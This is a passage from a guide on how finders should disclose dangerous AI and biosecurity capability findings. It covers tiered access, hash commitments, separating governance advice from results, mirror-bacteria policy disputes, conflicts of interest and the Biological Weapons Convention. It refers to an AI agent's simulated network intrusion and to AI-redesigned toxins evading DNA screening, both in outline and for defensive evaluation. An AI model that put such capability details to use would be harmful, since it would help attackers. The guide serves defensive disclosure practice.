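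Microsoft does not say in its account what evidence would trigger declassification. A finder who adopts the same system should set a date to review what is being withheld, because a custodian risks blame for releasing material too early but is rarely blamed for keeping it too long.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

IBBIS controls access to one project's files. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal covers a broader problem, which is how AI developers should report tests of what their models can do in biology. It reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies and has three tiers:

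| Tier | Who sees the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' experience, models tested, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques used to improve the model's performance |
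| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of training data, and private test sets |

These placements are only defaults, and many depend on the results. For example, a report should normally name the model, but not if the test found an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. The proposal is unclear about what to do when the public can already use such a model. One passage favours naming it so that outside experts can help, while another says the information should stay private.

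Information about a tier 3 weakness can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. If no one can patch a capability, the end of that period may be the only basis for wider release.

Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The company has less to withhold in that case, and outsiders need the details to check a claim that might justify releasing the model. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the company might publish only the overall level of risk.

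This makes sense for each report separately, but across all reports, reassuring results would appear in detail and alarming ones only in outline. Readers of the public literature would then learn far more about what models cannot do than about what they can. If companies always named the model except when it was dangerous, readers could also infer danger from a missing name. Companies could reduce both problems by committing before each test to publish a minimum set of facts, including the overall level of risk, whatever the result.

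The experts also disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that testers use to get better performance from a model. Many were in favor, but not enough agreed to put the techniques in tier 1. Without some account of them, a reader cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

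Some of the restrictions protect companies as well as the public. The Forum lists proprietary concerns among its reasons for keeping training data and some test sets private. An outside finder who uses the tiers should separate proprietary concerns from security concerns, and may have no reason to protect a company's commercial interests unless a contract requires it.

### Proving that a finding existed

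A finder who withholds a report may later need to prove when they had it. Publishing a hash, a short code computed from the report, can prove this if the finder does it carefully.

This technique, a hash commitment, takes four steps:

1. Save the final report, R, and keep an exact copy.
2. Generate a long random string, s, and keep it secret.
3. Compute c = H(s, R), the hash of the string followed by the report, and publish c.
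4. When the report comes out, publish s and R so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a different report that produces the same code, so the finder cannot change the report afterwards.

The random string stops people from working out the hashed text by guessing. Suppose the team in the worked example hashed only the sentence "The agent completed the intrusion in 4 of 20 runs". Someone who guessed the wording could hash all 21 versions, from 0 to 20, and see which one matched. If the team hashed the sentence together with a random 256-bit string, that person would have about 10^77 possible strings to try for each version, which is far too many.

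Anthropic's dashboard of software flaws at first shows only a hash for each flaw and the date of the commitment. The SHA-3-512 hash is computed from a document that includes the flaw's description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the code that demonstrates it. The document follows strict formatting rules because one extra space would change its hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document so that readers can check it against the hash.

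Anthropic does not list a random string among the document's contents. Omitting one is probably safe in most cases, because an outsider would have to guess the exact wording of a long technical description. A finder who commits to a short or predictable report should include a random string.

A matching hash does not show that the finding is true, that the finder did the experiment, that nobody else found the threat earlier, or that the finder told anyone who could act. The date is only as reliable as the place where the hash appeared. Anthropic, for example, controls its own dashboard and once moved some of the dates on it by a day when it changed time zones. A finder can avoid relying on their own website by including the hash in the first messages to the developer and a public body, who will then have dated copies.

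A dishonest finder could also commit to a hundred predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from its list, even after withdrawing a finding, so readers can see how many commitments it made.

Hashes can also support tiered access. If a public paper includes the hash of each restricted file, a researcher who later obtains the file can confirm that nobody has altered it since publication.

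### The case against withholding

One drawback of withholding data and code, even when the danger is real, is that other scientists cannot check the result. Microsoft responds that qualified researchers can get both from IBBIS. The 2026 study of gene fragments reused data from the original project, but its authors included all twelve from the *Science* paper. A better test of the access system would be a replication by outside scientists who would be happy to prove the original result wrong.

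Harmless substitutes are often a better solution. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their safe proteins as a general benchmark, so another laboratory can test the same question without handling a toxin. The team in the worked example could publish a second simulated network that works like the first but does not resemble any real company's system.

Another objection is that tiered access creates gatekeepers. A committee may trust a well-known university more than a small laboratory in a poor country, or hesitate to help a critic. At IBBIS, one staff member is an author of the *Science* paper and Microsoft paid for the endowment, so a sceptic has to request the evidence from an organisation with ties to the people who produced it. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but it would help if custodians published their criteria, counted their refusals and let applicants appeal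 to someone independent.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) deals with the same problem for software. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says access should depend on the risk of each tool and security must be balanced with fair access. Security and fair access can conflict because checking an unfamiliar applicant takes more work than approving a familiar one.

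Restricting access also does less damage when less information is restricted. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 expert-curated prompts for sorting biological information by risk, is meant to isolate the "tiny fraction" that could contribute to a catastrophe and leave the rest open. If that fraction is tiny, most biologists would never have to apply to a committee. Agreeing on the boundary is difficult, though, because a cautious institution can always restrict a little more.

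The most serious objection to secrecy is that it lets people make claims that outsiders cannot check. A company could exaggerate a danger, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2, or understate one by withholding the evidence. Because a promise of good faith does not answer either suspicion, the finder should say what they withheld and why, and name an independent person who has seen it and confirmed the result.

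If AISI had agreed to do this for the worked example, the published report could include this statement:

> We have withheld the agent's instructions and the run records because they could help someone carry out a similar attack. AISI has examined them and confirmed that the agent succeeded in 4 of 20 runs. Researchers can apply to us for access, and AISI will review any refusal. We print the hashes of the withheld files below. We will decide by 30 April 2028 whether to release the files.

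## Adding governance analysis to a technical finding

Officials who read about a new danger will want to know what to do about it, and they can't learn that from a technical result alone. A report's governance analysis covers which controls could reduce the danger, who could apply them, and whether their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. Finders usually know much less about these subjects than about their own experiment. They have to decide whether to include such an analysis and how to keep it separate from what they measured.

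### Whether to publish the two together

An official who learns that an agent completed a simulated intrusion in 4 of 20 runs cannot tell from that number whether an existing policy has become inadequate. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that organisations making sweeping claims about AI and security should publish evidence that policymakers can use, such as what it costs to find a flaw and how maintainers respond. It thinks companies could have improved public analysis before the Trump administration's 2026 executive order on AI by releasing this evidence in time.

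The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), an American genomics laboratory, has long published governance analysis alongside technical findings. According to JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, when the institute announced the first self-replicating bacterial cell with a synthetic genome in 2010, it also set out the ethical and societal implications.

The case for keeping governance analysis separate from a technical finding comes largely from a dispute about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. The research organisation RAND wrote *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* only to establish the facts, so that later policy debates could start from a common understanding. Another reason for separation is that researchers may lack the expertise to make policy recommendations. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision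 Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, warn that scientists and bioethicists who propose limits often make assumptions about what the public values.

Doubt about either the technical finding or the governance analysis can also spread to the other. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well. He also compared the proposed limits to "banning the transistor" for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. These are separate objections, but a reader who finds the proposed limits absurd may dismiss the biological warning as well.

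These are good reasons to keep the policy analysis separate from the technical finding, but not to withhold it. A finder can address most of these concerns by working with someone who knows the relevant agencies and by explaining exactly how the result supports the advice.

### Four steps from a finding to a recommendation

1. Name the step towards harm that the finding changes.
2. List the controls that act at that step.
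3. Name who has authority over each control.
4. State what further evidence would change the recommendation.

RAND's researchers follow a similar order in their programme on *Mirror Life*. They assess how close the science is, identify who might pursue it and why, and then list what could stop it.

In their preprint on the Paraphrase Project's tests of DNA screening, Wittmann and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Their finding concerns only one step in an attack, getting an order past the screening software. It did not show that an attacker could make a working toxin or deliver it to anyone.

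Several controls apply at that step, including the screening software, customer checks, and records of past orders. The software's makers can change how it detects sequences, each synthesis company decides whom to supply, and a legislature would have to decide whether to make screening compulsory. The project's evidence best supports improving the software, because that is what the team tested. A recommendation about customer checks would need other evidence.

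The third step also removes sentences that begin "policymakers should". If the authors can't name the person or body that would act, they probably don't yet know whether anyone could. They need to check separately whether the law gives that body the power to act.

### Why the finding is never enough

A recommendation about what someone ought to do can draw on a finding about what happened in an experiment, but it also needs assumptions about the world outside the experiment and about which tradeoffs are acceptable.

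People who accept the same result may disagree about these assumptions. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is an objection to the assumption that the companies would have treated an unknown customer the same way, not to the count, and any recommendation for stricter screening depends heavily on that assumption.

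In the worked example, suppose the team wants the UK's NCSC to advise small companies to monitor their networks for intruders. Written out in full, the argument would be:

| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | In a simulated company network with no active defenders, the agent completed the intrusion in 4 of 20 runs. The same tools without the model completed it in 0 of 20. | The run records |
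| Assumption 1 | Many small companies have networks that are about as weak and that nobody monitors. | Surveys of real networks, which the team would have to find |
| Assumption 2 | Criminals can get this model or a similar one and make it attack. | Evidence about access and safeguards |
| **Assumption 3 (carries most weight)** | Monitoring would detect the agent in time for someone to stop it. | None from this experiment |
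| Assumption 4 | The harm avoided would justify the cost to small companies. | Cost estimates and a value judgement |
| Recommendation | NCSC should advise small companies to monitor their networks for intruders. | The finding and all four assumptions |

To find the assumption that the advice depends on most, the team can suppose in turn that each one is false. If few networks are as weak as the simulated one, the advice helps fewer companies. If criminals cannot use the model, the advice is less urgent, though monitoring might still catch human intruders. But if the agent works too fast or too quietly for monitoring to stop it, companies would pay for protection that fails against this threat.

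Assumption 3 is also easy to mistake for part of the finding. The team tested the agent only on a network without monitoring, so it doesn't know whether monitoring would have kept the agent out. It could repeat the test with monitoring software and a person responding to alerts. If the agent succeeded in none of 40 runs, the top of the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 9%, which would support the advice for networks like this one. If it succeeded in eight of 40, the same 20% rate as before, the team would have a reason to recommend something else.

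No experiment can settle Assumption 4 completely. Two officials could agree on the costs and the likely number of attacks and still disagree about how much small companies should have to spend.

The same finding could support different advice under different assumptions. If no comparable model were available, the team might ask the developer to restrict access to its model. If anyone could download an equally capable model, that restriction would achieve little.

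### A short article with a long technical report

On 12 December 2024, *Science* published Adamala, Agashe and colleagues' *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), a three-page policy article. It had 38 authors in nine countries, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024). The evidence came out at the same time in a separate 299-page technical report, which had 24 authors, according to Myers's *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*.

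The group warned that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and so spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections. It recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also wanted funders to make clear that they would not support research aimed at creating them, according to a passage quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*.

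Nobody can yet make mirror bacteria, and the group thought the ability was at least a decade away, so its central finding was a forecast, not a demonstrated capability threat. The case is still useful to finders because it shows how to pair a technical assessment with a policy recommendation.

Officials could read the article in a few minutes, and specialists could check the reasoning in the report, but the qualifications were mostly in the report. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* noted that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report, whereas the article states firmly that mirror organisms should not be created. These positions are consistent because people can reasonably refuse to risk an irreversible catastrophe even if they are unsure how likely it is. But an article that relies on this attitude to risk should state it as an assumption.

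The three-page *Science* article also had little room for policy. Evans and colleagues agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but call the statement "strong but incomplete" because it does not specify which earlier research should remain acceptable. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also co-wrote the article. JCVI, where some of its other authors work, recommends that research on individual mirror molecules continue.

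Later proposals show how much the advice depends on what people add to the biology:

| Source | Added assumption | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | No likely countermeasure would be sufficient | Do not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria |
| Evans and colleagues | Researchers will respect a clear barrier and reassess when they reach it | Consider prohibiting, for now, the creation of a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins |
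| Ting Zhu | There will be time to regulate after someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts | Continue basic research and revisit policy at that point |
| Kalra and colleagues | There will be few reliable warnings before the first mirror organism exists | Begin building international restraint now, especially with China |

In the *Nature* comment *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Ting Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, accepts that some mirror organisms could be harmful but points out that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Kalra, Crawford and eight colleagues (2026) wrote *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* for RAND. Only one of them, Matthew Nicotra, also co-wrote the *Science* article. In the summary reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire,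 they treat the experts' risk assessment as sufficient reason to plan now.

Zhu and RAND disagree mainly about warning time. Zhu's four years are good evidence that mirror bacteria are still a long way off, but weaker evidence about how long the last stage would take, because methods may have improved greatly by the time anyone builds an ordinary cell from its parts. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes a different assumption. It accepts that their barriers could help legitimate researchers deliberate, but objects that Evans and colleagues give too little attention to people who would create mirror organisms to cause harm.

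The article quickly reached governments. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) reports that the UK Government Office for Science held an expert meeting on the subject in January 2025, and that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the group's recommendations that September. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UK's main research funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The article's format may have helped, but so might its alarming subject and the two Nobel laureates among its authors.

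### A single paper with recommendations

Wittmann and colleagues' December 2024 preprint on DNA screening, subtitled *Process, Results, and Recommendations*, put all three in one document. The same twelve people tested the software, helped to repair it and advised on what to do next. This combined format makes it easier to compare the advice with the evidence, and it suits recommendations about how to run such a project, because the authors had just run one.

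The drawback is that the technical finding and the governance analysis have to go through review and revision together, although they may need different reviewers. When the work appeared in *Science* in October 2025, neither its title nor the summary on co-author Eric Horvitz's website mentioned recommendations. Advice may become less prominent in a journal version, which matters if the finder wants officials to see it.

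A single paper is usually enough if the recommendation concerns a control that the team tested, such as a software patch. A separate policy document is better if the advice would affect a whole industry or field of research, because such advice needs other evidence and probably other authors. The team in the worked example never tested monitoring, so it could write a short policy note with someone who knows how small companies protect their networks and publish it alongside the paper.

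### Declaring interests

Authors may profit from publicising a threat, from selling a defence against it or from the policies they recommend. A developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model also advertises how powerful the model is. The Atlantic Council warns AI companies against using the flaws they find as "leverage to win enterprise contracts".

For example, two people who co-wrote the DNA screening study have a commercial interest in the defence. James Diggans is a vice president of Twist Bioscience, which sells DNA, and Kevin Flyangolts founded Aclid, which makes screening software. Both signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to make screening compulsory, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Such a law could bring customers to Aclid and impose costs on Twist's competitors that Twist already bears.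 Twist also announced the study on its website for investors. These interests don't show that the study or the letter is wrong, and the project needed people who understood commercial screening, but readers should know about them when they judge the policy.

Interests in policy advice are easier to overlook. JCVI usefully states that it and the staff involved received no funding related to the mirror-bacteria research, but funding is only one kind of interest. People who co-wrote the *Science* article also set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan. The fund later asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to hold a workshop on the subject. Anyone who founds an organisation to deal with a danger has some stake in others continuing to take it seriously.

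Asimov Press reports that two of the same authors, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had also once hoped to help create mirror life. Their change of mind is a reason to think them sincere, though they could still be mistaken. Zhu has the opposite interest. He has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and Evans and colleagues suggest a barrier that would stop him. *Nature* notes that he declares competing interests but sends readers to a web page for the details.

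A declaration is more useful next to the recommendation it affects. It should say what the author sells, who paid for the work, who could veto the text, and which recommendation could bring the author money or influence. If possible, someone without that interest should judge the assumption that carries most weight. In the worked example, the declaration might read:

> One of us works for a company that sells network monitoring, and our recommendation could increase its sales. She helped design the test but did not score the runs. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in monitoring assessed our assumption that it would stop the agent.

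### Labels that make quotation safer

Consensus reports from the National Academies typically contain separate findings, conclusions and recommendations (*Mirror Image Biology*, the 2026 proceedings of the workshop, describes the format). Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, independent reviewers check that the evidence and arguments in a report support all three. A finder can use similar labels:

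- A **finding** is what the team measured, with the conditions.
- A **judgement** is what the authors infer or assume beyond the measurements.
- A **proposal** is what a named person or body should do, with the judgement it depends on.

The labels help only if authors apply them strictly. IFP's policy report *How to secure the DNA supply chain* lists its findings before its recommendations, but one finding is that roughly 80% of commercial DNA providers would have to screen their orders to reduce risk meaningfully. That figure depends on how attackers would behave, so it would be safer to call it a judgement.

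Proposals also differ in how well established they are. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* marks each of its recommendations as existing best practice, emerging best practice or a future proposal, and shows which already appear in government or industry guidance. An official can then see which recommendations companies already follow and which are new ideas.

Other people will still quote sentences without their labels. MacKenzie and colleagues, for example, summarise the *Science* article's proposal as "banning mirror life research", a phrase that could include the work on mirror molecules that JCVI wants to continue. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, advise governments to anticipate misperceptions and inaccuracies. A proposal, like a result, should therefore include its main condition in the same sentence.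 "NCSC should advise small companies to monitor their networks" is easy to quote as if the experiment had proved it. "If further tests show that monitoring stops the agent, NCSC should advise small companies to use it" is harder to misuse, because anyone quoting it would have to cut part of the sentence to remove the condition.

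## Claims about treaties and international law

Governance analysis often includes a claim about international law, such as "no treaty covers AI-designed toxins". If such a claim is wrong, officials may spend years negotiating a rule that already exists, and a government that wants to weaken the existing rule can quote the report. Most mistakes come from not checking whom a treaty binds, what its text covers and whether anyone enforces it.

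### Whom a treaty binds, and from when

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the main rules for making and interpreting treaties. A state becomes a party to a treaty, or a "state party", once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it.

A state usually becomes bound by a treaty in several steps. A representative signs the text, and the government later ratifies it, often after parliament has approved. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, such as a minimum number of ratifications. A state that has signed but not ratified does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under a few treaties, signature alone binds the state.

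A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them, but a rule in the treaty may still bind that state as custom, a general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. For example, the United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as custom. It is therefore unsafe to write that a state must comply with a treaty because it signed, or that it has no obligation because it never joined.

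Governments also make many promises that are not treaties, and they can talk for years without promising anything. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A report that described this as an agreement to regulate such weapons would be wrong.

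Companies and researchers cannot join these treaties. Their conduct is mainly governed by national law, which may follow a treaty closely, loosely or not at all. If a company does something that a weapons treaty forbids states to do, the accurate claim is usually that the company may have broken the national law that implements the treaty.

### How lawyers read a treaty

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and later practice that shows they agree on its meaning. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 allows other material, including records of the negotiations. Neither article lists a scientist's view of what the treaty should cover or a newspaper's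 summary of it.

In August 2026, for example, diplomats disagreed about an earlier request for governments to provide information "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that delegates checked the other five official languages, and all five versions meant every two years. The countries' later practice also fitted that reading. A finder who had read only the English text could have wrongly accused a government that reported every two years of missing three out of every four reports.

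The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entered into force in 1980 and applies only to treaties that states concluded afterwards. Lawyers still use its rules of interpretation for older treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, because courts treat those rules as customary international law.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons but not their development or possession. The BWC has 189 states parties.

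Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain:

- biological agents or toxins, if their type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes";
- any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed to use them in war or for another hostile purpose.

Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion. It defines a weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of agents or technologies. A government laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine. If the same government grew hundreds of litres and could give no peaceful reason, it would be in breach even if it had never built a bomb.

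The criterion refers to types and quantities, which investigators can measure. They can then check whether the government's explanation fits what they found. Evidence other than a confession could therefore prove a breach, even though people often describe the criterion as a test of intent.

### "No treaty covers this"

A statement that no treaty covers a technology usually means that no treaty mentions it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does not mention AI, but Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a toxin that a state designs with AI for use as a weapon is as illegal as one it extracts from a plant for the same purpose.

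Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, make the same argument about DNA that companies synthesise to order. They add that the treaty's parties declared at a 2011 review conference that Article I covers every advance in the life sciences and in any other science relevant to the treaty. A 2022 summary of the parties' past agreements mentions agents "artificially created or altered" and synthetic versions of toxins.

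Alexanian and colleagues also cite a general principle that international law is neutral between technologies. This is their weakest argument, because such a general principle settles few disputes about a particular treaty. Article I and the 2011 declaration are much stronger evidence, since the parties agreed to them. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at the University of Cambridge, reaches the same conclusion as Alexanian and colleagues, calling the use of AI "immaterial" to whether the treaty applies.

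The legal point does not depend on how much AI helps. Sundaram stresses that making a biological weapon takes practical skill that a chatbot's instructions may not supply, but a state that tried to make one with an unhelpful AI system and failed could still have broken its promise never to develop one.

A finder could write:

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological and toxin weapons regardless of how a state designs or makes them, although it does not mention AI.

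### "This violates the treaty"

To support a claim that a state breached a treaty, an author needs to identify the state, show that the treaty bound it at the time, name the article, and state the facts that amount to a breach. Reports of capability threats rarely contain all of this.

In the Paraphrase Project, Microsoft and its partners redesigned toxins on computers to test DNA screening. They are not states, so they cannot be parties to the BWC. They made no toxins, and their purpose was to improve a defence. If a government laboratory had done the same work, the treaty's exception for protective purposes would have been a strong answer to any accusation.

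However, a government cannot make a programme lawful by calling it defensive. Large stocks of a toxin or a device for spraying it would be hard to explain as a test of screening software. Outsiders can also find it difficult to judge a programme's purpose, because defensive research may need the same tools as a weapons programme. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) warn in *Redefining Biological Weapons* that the tools for defending against an AI-designed pathogen could also be used to create it.

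For a study like the Paraphrase Project, the defensible statement is modest:

> We designed the sequences on a computer to test a defence and made no toxins. We know of no facts that would make this study a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention by any state.

Even that statement leaves open whether the researchers complied with national law, which may require a permit for work that no treaty forbids.

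### "The treaty bans this model"

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons and equipment designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes. A general protein-design model doesn't fit that description, even if someone could use it to design a toxin. Medical researchers use the same models to design drugs.

If a government built a model specifically for a biological weapons programme, other states could reasonably treat the model as part of a banned programme, because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to "develop" biological weapons as well as to produce them. The programme would be the breach, and a hospital in another country could still lawfully use similar software.

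A finder who wants governments to restrict a model should say so as a proposal. For example:

> The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits a state party from using this model, or any other tool, to develop a biological weapon, but it does not prohibit the model itself. We propose that the developer restrict access to the model.

### "There is a loophole"

A treaty has a gap in coverage if no rule forbids the act, and a gap in enforcement if a rule forbids it but nobody is likely to detect a breach or respond to it. The word "loophole" suggests a gap in coverage, but the evidence cited for one often shows a gap in enforcement. The difference affects the remedy, because new treaty language will not fix a lack of laboratory inspections.

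Two entries in a 2025 competition run by the nonprofit NTI seem to disagree about whether the BWC's definition covers new technology. Borkar and colleagues argue that technology is outpacing the definition and has created an "accountability vacuum". Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, find the definition broad enough to cover AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and other new technology. In their view, the treaty's weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove and nobody has a mandate to verify compliance.

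The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Borkar and colleagues also regard the general purpose criterion as the treaty's strength. They are worried about two threats that they think governments have overlooked:

- Microbes that attack materials. Some bacteria already corrode steel pipes and concrete sewers, and someone might engineer them to work faster.
- Cyberattacks on biology. A hacker could alter an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machine produces a toxin's gene, or could stop a factory from making vaccines. In 2017 the NotPetya malware halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months.

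Borkar and colleagues want states to add harm to "inanimate entities" to the definition of a biological agent, and to add digital systems and computer code to the definition of a weapon. But Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention probably already covers a microbe that a state engineers to destroy another country's pipelines, because the article is not limited to agents that cause disease and such a microbe has no peaceful justification. Their more convincing point is that such microbes fall outside many of the lists regulators use to decide which laboratories to supervise.

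The hacked DNA machine is not a convincing gap in coverage either, because Borkar and colleagues call the cyberattack a new "method of production", and Article I applies whatever the method of production. Their best example is the vaccine factory. An attack that only stops production creates no biological agent, so the BWC doesn't cover it, although national criminal law and other rules of international law may.

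It is still uncertain how states would read the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in a real dispute. Bijl and colleagues describe one from 1996, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading an insect crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. In the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the BWC does not cover insects. A finder should therefore write "probably covers" where the parties have not settled the point.

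| Situation | Does a ban apply? | What could prevent enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI to design and make a toxin weapon | Yes, if it is a party | The BWC has no inspectors |
| A private group does the same | National criminal law should forbid it, but may not in every country | Police may not know, or may lack the necessary law |
| A state engineers a microbe to destroy pipelines | Probably, under Article I | No BWC body can settle a dispute about the meaning |
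| A state hacks a DNA machine to make a toxin for use as a weapon | Yes, under Article I | It would be hard to prove who did it |
| Malware stops a vaccine factory | Not under the BWC, but other law may apply | It would be hard to prove who did it |

### Why nobody inspects

In the 1990s, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the BWC, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The treaty still has no standing body to verify compliance. Parties can consult one another about a suspected breach or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action. In 2022 Russia told the Security Council that it had evidence of US-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other countries rejected the accusation and said Russia was spreading disinformation.

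The parties also file voluntary reports about their laboratories and other relevant activities to build confidence. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) notes that 60 of the 189 parties have reported every year since 2020, while 35 had never reported by mid-2025. It attributes the missing reports mainly to a lack of staff and continuity, and less to political resistance. A missing report is therefore poor evidence of a secret weapons programme.

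In 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the treaty, including through verification. According to CBW Events, delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6% of the text of the group's final report by the second day of its August 2026 session, but they can withdraw that agreement until they have agreed the whole document. The group works by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The group's last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference is due to consider its work in 2027. Until the parties adopt something, a report on an AI capability threat should not describe any part of the draft as an obligation.

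Bijl and colleagues propose a way to assess laboratories without proving intent. Inspectors would grade each laboratory from 1 to 4 on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, and could average the grades. A poor average could trigger an investigation without directly accusing the country of making weapons. But the average could hide a serious problem. A laboratory with the worst grade for technical risk and the best grade for everything else would score 1.75, close to the level for work that is probably peaceful. Bijl and colleagues also acknowledge that states may resist inspections for fear of espionage, and that the BWC lacks the trained inspectors the plan would need.

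In a report, the point about enforcement can be brief:

> The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits a state party from making this weapon. The treaty has no inspectors, so other states might not discover a breach.

### "States are obliged to act"

Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. The article does not list these measures, but the parties have agreed at review conferences that the measures include criminal laws, and that governments should prevent anyone, including terrorists and criminals, from doing what the treaty forbids.

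UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) adds duties for all UN members, including countries outside the BWC. It is not a treaty, but the Council's powers under the UN Charter make it binding. Governments must have effective laws that prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control related materials, including their export.

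Saying that governments must require DNA companies to screen their orders goes a step further. Alexanian and colleagues argue that controls under the BWC and Resolution 1540 should extend to synthetic DNA, and that screening is the best way to do this while leaving peaceful research alone. The BWC also requires parties to avoid hampering peaceful biology. Two of the paper's four authors work for IBBIS, which develops screening tools. The argument is reasonable, but it is about whether screening is a good way to meet the duty, and a government could claim to meet it by other means. Alexanian and colleagues themselves recommend that the parties formally recognise screening as "consistent with" their obligations, which is weaker than calling it compulsory.

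The chapter also cites wide support for screening as possible evidence of state practice. That support comes partly from companies, scientists and non-governmental organisations, whose opinions are not state practice. Governments' actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Every country in the chapter's review that was known to have DNA synthesis companies controls exports of some genetic material, but few expressly control it within their own borders. A company may therefore need a licence to send a sequence abroad but not to send it within the country. This may be a gap in national implementation even if the treaty itself has no gap.

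A finder should say which part is law and which part is advice:

> Article IV requires each party to take the measures necessary to prevent the development of biological weapons. It does not mention DNA screening. In our judgement, compulsory screening would be an effective way to meet this duty.

### Ricin and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Ricin is a poison from the seeds of the castor oil plant. The BWC covers it as a toxin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997, also covers it as a toxic chemical. A report on redesigned ricin that discusses only the BWC is therefore incomplete.

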